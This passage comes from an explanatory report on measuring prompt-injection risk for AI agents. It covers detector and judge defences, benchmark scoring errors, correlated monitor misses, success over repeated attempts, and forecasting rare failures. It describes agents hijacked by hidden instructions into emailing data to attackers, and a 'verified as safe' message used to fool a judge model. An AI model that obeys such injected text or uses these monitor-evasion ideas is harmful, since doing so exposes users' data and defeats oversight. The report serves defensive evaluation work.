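| None | 1 of 43 (2.3%) | 4 of 52 (7.7%) |
| Fixed rules for tool calls | 1 of 43 (2.3%) | 3 of 52 (5.8%) |
| Limited tools | 0 of 43 (0%) | 3 of 52 (5.8%) |
| Model as judge | 1 of 43 (2.3%) | 6 of 52 (11.5%) |

The judge missed the only working attack and seems to have caused two more task failures, but these results are too few to support much of a conclusion. Recall on working attacks is zero out of one, with an exact interval from 0% to 97.5%. Two extra failures in 52 tasks could also be chance. Shaw calculates that reliably detecting even a fall in attack success from 60% to 35% would take 62 attacks per defence, and calls it "noise" to name any of these defences the best.

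Other defences have had clearer drawbacks. TaskShield checks whether the agent is keeping to the user's task. Rassul and Rashid cite figures showing that only 2.07% of attacks succeeded against it, but that it blocked about 30% of legitimate requests. MELON runs the agent a second time with key information hidden and compares its actions in the two runs. It had a false-alarm rate of 9.28% and doubled the computation. CaMeL, which tracks the data behind each tool call and restricts what the agent may do with it, lowered task completion from 84% to 77%.

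Completing the user's task doesn't show that the agent was safe either. On OpenClaw, Bai and colleagues found that in 59% of runs the agent finished the task while also carrying out the attack or leaving some lasting trace of it. A user who checked only whether the task was done would have missed this.

### When the test itself is faulty

An attack success rate is only as reliable as the software that runs and scores the attacks. Shaw found errors in one benchmark that greatly changed its results. The reported attack success rate against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, fell from 62.8% to zero out of 43 after corrections.

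The benchmark failed to deliver 39 of its 43 attacks. Each scenario described in words where the malicious text should go, but the software recognised only four exact descriptions. For any other description, it inserted nothing and gave no warning. The affected scenarios still ran on default content that contained one fixed attack, and they counted as separate trials.

The 43 trials therefore tested about five different attacks. If a detector had stopped them all, the published result would have been zero successes in 43 trials, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. Counting each different attack only once gives zero successes in five, which is compatible with a rate of up to 45%.

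The software also counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used a tool that the attacker wanted it to use, for any purpose. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to confirm that the vendors on a checklist are in a database, and a hidden comment contains instructions to look up the vendors' bank details and email them to an outside address. Both tasks require a database query, so the software would have counted the agent as hijacked even if it ignored the comment and did only what the user asked.

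Shaw scored the same 258 recorded attack runs in two ways. Judging by the name of the tool gave a success rate of 21.7%, while checking what the agent did with the tool gave 1.2%. The error from judging by name could also make a poor detector look good, because the software would record one fewer successful attack if the detector blocked the user's own database query.

The corrected software requires an exact location for each attack and stops if that location doesn't exist. It counts a success only if the details of a tool call match the attacker's goal, such as sending an email to the attacker's address. It also saves a record of every run so others can check the score.

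Llama's corrected score does not show that the model is safe. It read the malicious text in 41 of the 43 scenarios and never obeyed it, but the attacks were fixed and fairly subtle, and Shaw warns that cruder or adaptive ones might work. Even for attacks like these, the 95% interval for the attack success rate extends to 8.2%. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B failed all ten simple tool-use tests. Its attack success rate would have been low because it couldn't do anything, so Shaw describes its security as unmeasurable.

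Even a sound test may measure only part of the system. In July 2025, OpenAI published four prompt-injection scores for ChatGPT agent and stated that they covered the model's behaviour, not the full set of defences.

| Test | Attacks resisted by ChatGPT agent | By Operator with GPT-4o | By Operator with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions or data theft, text browser | 99.5% | Not given | Not given |
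| Irrelevant instructions, visual browser | 95% | 82% | 89% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation | 78% | 75% | 80% |
| Theft of data the agent has to fetch | 67% | 58% | 75% |

In the last row, a third of attacks succeeded against the model alone. This is the first term of the end-to-end formula, and OpenAI did not publish the second. If every flag stopped the attack, 0.3% of all attacks would succeed if the monitors caught 99% of the working ones, and 16.5% would succeed if they caught half. Readers can't tell which is closer to the truth, so it would be equally wrong to treat 33% as the risk to users and to assume that the monitors removed that risk.

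### Why miss rates can't simply be multiplied

Companies usually run several defences together. OpenAI's tests of Operator could not support a combined failure rate calculated by multiplying the rates for each defence, and OpenAI did not claim one. The final model was susceptible to 23% of 31 injection scenarios, and the monitor missed 1.3% of 77 attempts. In another test, with 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation before 92% of risky actions such as sending an email, so it failed to ask 8% of the time. Multiplying the three failure rates would give 0.02%, or about one attack in 4,000.

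The correct calculation for three defences is

chance that all fail = chance that A fails × chance that B fails when A has failed × chance that C fails when A and B have failed

The figures for Operator come from three different sets of cases, and they don't measure how likely one defence is to fail when another already has. An attack that fools the model may be more convincing than average, and therefore harder for the monitor to recognise. The confirmation test measured how often Operator asked the user to confirm risky actions in general, but an injection might tell the agent that the user has already agreed.

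In the one relevant result OpenAI published, the monitor caught the only truly concerning scenario that still worked on the final model. With a sample of one, the exact 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 2.5% to 100%.

If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks, both could miss the same 10%, or they could have no misses in common. With miss rates m₁ and m₂ and a correlation φ between their misses, the share that both miss is

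m₁ × m₂ + φ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

With no correlation, two 10% miss rates give 1%. A correlation of 0.3 raises that to 3.7%, nearly four times as much.

Detectors often share weaknesses. In *Confidently Wrong*, ProtectAI v2 and Prompt Guard 2 (86M) each missed 104 of the 150 attacks that tried to change the form of the answer. If their misses were independent, about 72 attacks (48%) would get past both. The actual number could be anywhere from 58 to 104. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 missed 97% of these attacks, and a language model acting as a judge missed 80.5%. This was the judge's worst attack type too, although the judge works quite differently from the classifiers.

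The scores also rule out one common way of combining defences, in which a fast detector passes only its uncertain cases to a slower one. The missed attacks had an average attack score of about 0.01 or less, out of a maximum of 1. Scores that low mark an input as clearly safe, so the attacks would never have reached the second detector.

Combining different types of detector can also let fewer attacks through than multiplying their miss rates would suggest. In a further experiment, each attack included a message telling the judge that the content was verified as safe. The judge's miss rate rose from 71% to 81%, but the message made the attacks much easier for the classifiers to detect. The miss rate fell from 56% to 4% for Prompt Guard 2 (86M) and from 68% to 19% for ProtectAI v2. An attacker who used this message against the judge and Prompt Guard 2 together would get at most 4% of attacks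 past both.

Adding a defence can change how the agent responds to an attack. Rassul and Rashid tested spotlighting on GPT-4o-mini. This defence marks tool outputs as untrusted and tells the model to ignore any instructions inside them. Its developers had reported that it roughly halved attack success on GPT-3.5. The same reduction on GPT-4o-mini would have lowered attack success from 10.0% to about 5%. Instead, it rose to 13.3%, though with 512 runs in each condition, the rise could be due to chance.

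The alternative is to run all the defences together on the same attacks and count how many attacks get past all of them. If none of 77 attacks succeeded against the complete system, the true attack success rate could still be as high as 3.8%. Supporting a multiplied figure of one in 4,000 would take about 12,000 independent attacks with no successes.

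## Attack success over repeated attempts

A company may report that 2% of attacks succeed against its agent, but an attacker whose first email fails can send another. The attacker's chance of eventually succeeding depends on the number of attempts and on whether an attack that has failed could still work later. Two agents with the same success rate per attempt can therefore differ greatly in how likely a persistent attacker is to succeed.

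### From one attempt to many

Suppose every attempt has the same chance p of success, and the result of one attempt has no bearing on the next. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

At 2% per attempt, this gives 18% after 10 attempts and 87% after 100.

In practice, the chance varies between scenarios, meaning combinations of a user's task, the material the agent reads and the attacker's goal. An agent may resist every time in some scenarios and fail almost every time in others. The share of scenarios in which an attacker succeeds within k attempts is then

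1 − average of (1 − p)^k

The table shows three invented agents, all with an average success rate of 2% per attempt.

| Chance of success in each scenario | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% in every scenario | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 20% in a tenth of scenarios, zero in the rest | 2% | 9% | 10% |
| 100% in 2% of scenarios, zero in the rest | 2% | 2% | 2% |

If attempts succeed 2% of the time on average, the success rate over 100 attempts can be anywhere from 2% to 87%. For any given average, the rate over many attempts is highest when the chances are all equal and lowest when each is either 0% or 100%. An attacker who adapts after each failure might exceed 87%, because the chance of success would rise from one attempt to the next.

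Repeated attempts can get past detectors in the same way. If Operator's monitor had an independent 1.3% chance of missing each new attack, someone with 100 different attacks would have a 73% chance of getting at least one past it. Sending the same text to a small classifier 100 times wouldn't help, because the classifier would give it the same score each time.

Repeated attempts also carry a risk for the attacker. Anthropic, in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, notes that they increase the chance of detection. Suppose a company notices each failed attempt with probability d and then blocks the attacker permanently. Even with unlimited attempts, the attacker's chance of success is only

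p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × d)

Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the company blocks an attacker the first time it notices a failed attempt. The attacker's overall chance of success is then 3.9% if the company notices half of the failed attempts, and 29% if it notices one in 20. A detector can therefore reduce the number of attempts as well as stop individual attacks, if someone acts on its alarms. The benefit is smaller if a blocked attacker can return under another name.

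An attacker can also try many targets once each, as in Anthropic's example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. If the average success rate is 2%, the expected number of agents taken over is 20, however the chances vary. But if the agents are all alike and the result depends entirely on the email's wording, the attacker has a 98% chance of taking over none and a 2% chance of taking over all thousand, which is 50 times the expected number.

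### Why testers need to repeat each scenario

Testing each scenario once can't distinguish the three agents in the table. A randomly chosen scenario has a 2% chance of producing a successful attack against each agent, so a set of 77 would produce about 1.5 successes per agent on average. Even testing 10,000 scenarios once each would only give a more precise estimate of the 2%.

Repeated runs can help show whether attacks have a 2% chance of success in every scenario, or always succeed in 2% of scenarios and never in the rest. Suppose testers run 50 scenarios 20 times each. In the first case, they should see about 20 successes spread over about 17 scenarios. In the second, any successes will come in complete blocks of 20. But there is a 36% chance that none of the 50 scenarios is vulnerable, and then testers will see no successes in 1,000 runs. More runs of the same scenarios can't reveal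 vulnerable ones missing from the set, so testers have to add scenarios to find them.

Testers on a small budget can start by rerunning the attacks that worked. An attack that works in all ten reruns is clearly reliable, while one that fails in all ten probably has a chance of success below about 26%. Rerunning only the successful attacks misses scenarios where an attack failed the first time but might succeed on the fiftieth.

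With several runs of every scenario, testers can estimate the success rate for k attempts without assuming that scenarios are alike. For a scenario with c successes in n runs, they calculate the chance that k of those runs, picked at random, include at least one success:

1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

If an attack succeeds in one of ten runs of a scenario, its estimated chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts is 50%. Averaging these estimates over all scenarios gives the overall rate. The calculation works only up to the number of runs per scenario, so ten runs can't give a rate for 100 attempts without further assumptions.

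### Published results by number of attempts

The US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, gave an early example in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), which describes tests of an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo's simulated tasks. When testers made 25 attempts at each attack instead of one, the average success rate across five malicious goals rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had had a 57% chance of success, about six attempts would almost certainly have been enough, so the agent must have resisted some attacks far more reliably than others.

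Later results for Claude Opus 4.5 show the same pattern over more attempts. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100.

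A simple mixture fits these three figures closely. If 63% of cases had a 7.5% chance of success per attempt and the other 37% had none, the rates would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%. In that mixture, attempts beyond the hundredth would gain the attacker almost nothing. But the three figures are also consistent with the other 37% having a very small chance per attempt, in which case the rate would keep rising.

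Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, which a newer version replaced in November 2026, is more informative because it gives both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. In the coding and computer-use tests, Gray Swan's automated attacker made 200 attempts at each scenario. In the browser test, attacks by professional red-teamers had ten attempts at each scenario. The last column, calculated from the attempt success rates, shows how many scenarios would have had at least one success if attempts were equally likely to succeed in every scenario.

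| Test of Fable 5.1 | Injection safeguards | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Expected with equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | Off | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 40 |
| Coding, older attacker | Detector | 2.05% | 18 of 40 | 39 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Off | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Detector | 12.80% | 36 of 40 | 40 |
| Computer use | Off | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 |
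| Computer use | Detector | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 |
| Browser | Off | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 26 |
| Browser | Detector and action check | 0% | 0 of 110 | 0 |

Successes were concentrated in a minority of scenarios in the browser test, and in the coding test with the older attacker and the detector on. The computer-use test had only two successes in 2,800 attempts, too few to show any concentration.

The table also shows why a safeguard looks weaker when the attacker has many attempts. Against the older coding attacker, the detector cut successful attempts by 78% but vulnerable scenarios by only 42%. The difference was more extreme for Opus 5, where the detector reduced the stronger attacker's success per attempt from 91% to 18%, but the attacker still succeeded in all 40 scenarios. An 80% reduction that matters a great deal for a single attempt would hardly matter if the attacker had 200.

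These tests favour the attacker. Gray Swan trained its attacker on the test scenarios, though against earlier Claude models. Anthropic points out that real attackers seldom know the exact set-up or get so many attempts. The 200-attempt results are therefore best treated as a stress test.

Testing with few attempts can miss weaknesses. In the browser test without safeguards, 100 of the 110 scenarios had no success in ten attempts each. If each attempt in those 100 scenarios had a 0.1% chance of success, testers would see no successes in all 1,000 attempts about 37% of the time. With 100 attempts per scenario, the attacker would succeed at least once in about ten of the 100, raising the total number of scenarios with a success from ten to about 20.

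The success rate in the browser test also varied with which model answered. When a separate safety classifier detects cybersecurity or biology content, an older Claude model takes over from Fable 5.1. This happened in about 16% of attempts, and those attempts produced 21 of the 29 successes. The success rate was about 12% with an older model and 0.9% without one. A test without the substitution would have missed most of the successful attacks that users of that configuration could face.

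Models can rank differently by successful attempts than by vulnerable scenarios. In the computer-use test without safeguards, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 once in each of two scenarios, and against Opus 5 five times in a single scenario. Fable 5.1 therefore ranks better by attempts, and Opus 5 by scenarios. Anthropic attributes the difference in attempts to noise, and a difference of one scenario is no stronger evidence that either model is more resistant to attack.

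Success rates over many attempts can also hide how few scenarios were tested. VentureBeat reported rates for Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts of 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, which match 11 and 8 out of 14 after rounding. The later card also has 14 computer-use scenarios. If the earlier test used 14 too, the safeguards protected three more scenarios, and McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of at least 0.25. Making 200 attempts gives a good measurement of each scenario, but 14 scenarios would be too few to show how much the safeguards help in general.

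### When two success rates can be compared

Anthropic also published results on a Gray Swan benchmark with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks from public red-teaming competitions. The Claude models ran without safeguards specific to prompt injection.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

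Fable 5.1's curve is based on five successes in 7,124 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the success rate on one attempt would be 0.02% to 0.16%, which would put the rate for 15 attempts between about 0.3% and 2.4%. The runs share 37 scenarios, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. The curve also averages over settings with very different rates. At 15 attempts, the rate was 4.1% for computer use, 0.3% for coding and zero for other tools.

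OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its model GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% for robustness to indirect injection and 99.99% for direct injection, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). The first score implies that 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded. If that is the rate for single attempts, the rate of at least one success in 15 attempts could be from 2.9% to 35%, depending on how much the chance of success varies between attacks.

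Opus 5's attack success rate is 4.8% over 15 attempts and 0.4% for one attempt, so GPT-6 Sol's rate of 2.87% does not show that GPT-6 Sol is more robust. Comparing 2.87% with 0.4% would be sound only if the attacks, the attacker's goals and the rule for counting a success were the same.

OpenAI's result for GPT-6 Astra, 8.5% over 15 attempts on 1,810 curated attacks, looks more comparable to Anthropic's because the number of attempts is the same and the number of attacks is close. There are still reasons not to rank the models by these figures. Anthropic's results include its general blocking classifiers and the older models that take over when a classifier is triggered. Anthropic also says that models do worse on attacks from competitions in which they were targets, because red-teamers tailor attacks to them, so it reports only models that were not targets.

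Changes to a benchmark can affect the measured success rate as much as differences between models. In July 2026, The Decoder reported a success rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. The September card gives 4.8% for the same model and number of attempts. Between the two reports, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks and started counting answers from the substitute models, so the increase doesn't show that Opus 5 became less secure.

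Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions for comparing the attack success rates of two systems. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and the tests must measure those quantities validly. In practice, attackers must have the same goals and number of attempts against both systems, success must be defined the same way, and the scoring must be accurate for both.

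A published comparison of two ways to make a chatbot comply with harmful requests reported success rates of 89% and 31%, but the two methods made unequal numbers of attempts. For each request, the first method produced 392 responses (eight under each of 49 settings), and a scoring model picked the most promising one. The second method produced a single response to its final prompt. Even if each response had only a 1% chance of success, 392 independent responses would include at least one success 98% of the time. The gap in success rates is therefore not evidence that the first method is better.

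Chouldechova and colleagues also showed that the success rate over many attempts can change when the average rate for a single attempt hardly does, because the chance of success varies differently across requests. They gave 100 harmful requests to two small Llama 2 models under 49 settings, some of which made responses more random, and collected 49 responses per request under each setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose as responses became more random. This happened because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small chance.

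A test's stated goal may also differ from what its cases measure. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests from another team's study that were supposed to violate OpenAI's policy on political activities. They judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. A high success rate on such requests shows little about safety.

Scoring errors matter more as the number of attempts grows. Suppose the judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attacks as successes. With one attempt per scenario, this adds at most one percentage point to the success rate. With 200 attempts, a scenario in which the attack never works has an 87% chance of at least one false success. Testers who report rates over many attempts should check every scenario's first success by hand or use a precise automatic check.

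### From hundreds of tests to millions of items

A widely used agent may read millions of items a day, far more than any red-team set contains. The expected number of successful attacks is the number of attacks multiplied by their average success rate, even if the rate varies between scenarios. Suppose an agent reads 100 million items, of which one in 10,000 contains an attack. If one of 77 test attacks had succeeded with every defence running, the best estimate would be about 130 successes among the 10,000 attacks. The 95% interval for the success rate, 0.03% to 7%, would correspond to between three and 700 successes.

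That calculation assumes that real attacks resemble the ones in the test. A small test set often misses rare conditions under which the agent is very vulnerable. If attacks always worked on one attacked page in 1,000 and never on the others, a test of 77 random attacked pages would have only a 7% chance of including a vulnerable one. About ten in 10,000 attacks on that agent would still succeed, and more if attackers learned which pages to use.

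Testers can try to forecast rare failures by measuring how close the agent comes to failing, instead of only counting failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a method for estimating the probability, however small, that the model will respond to each test query in a specified harmful way. They then study how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of queries increases.

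Their forecast uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They convert each query's probability p of producing a harmful response to the score −ln(−ln p). Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score increases. They fit a line to this relationship in the test results and extend it to the number of queries expected in use.

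Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance (10^−6) of producing a harmful response, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000 (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by a third with every further tenfold increase in the number of queries, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a chance of 0.2%, and the riskiest of a million about 6.5%. Testing 1,000 queries once each would probably show no failures.

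The same example shows how sensitive such forecasts are to a single measurement. If the riskiest of the 1,000 queries had a chance of one in 32,000 instead, the forecast for a million queries would be 1.2%, so a threefold change in that measurement changes the forecast fivefold.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on up to a thousand times as many queries as they used to make them. The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the measured value 86% of the time. Forecasts this accurate can distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a 1% risk, but they can't be used to choose between two detectors with miss rates of 1% and 3%.

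The method assumes that the straight line continues beyond the data and that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test. But attackers choose what to send, so a successful attack would quickly become more common than it was in the test. Jones and colleagues studied behaviours such as giving dangerous chemical information and seeking power, so their accuracy figures may not apply to prompt injection.

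Small attack success rates are also harder to measure for agents than for single responses. A scenario with no successes in 200 runs could still have a success rate of up to 1.5% per attempt, and 200 runs are too few to reliably distinguish a rate of 1% from one in a million. Someone with access to the model's output probabilities can sometimes calculate the chance of a particular response directly. But an agent may take several steps before it does what the attacker wants, and each step can change what it reads next, so estimating the chance of the whole sequence might take thousands of runs per scenario.
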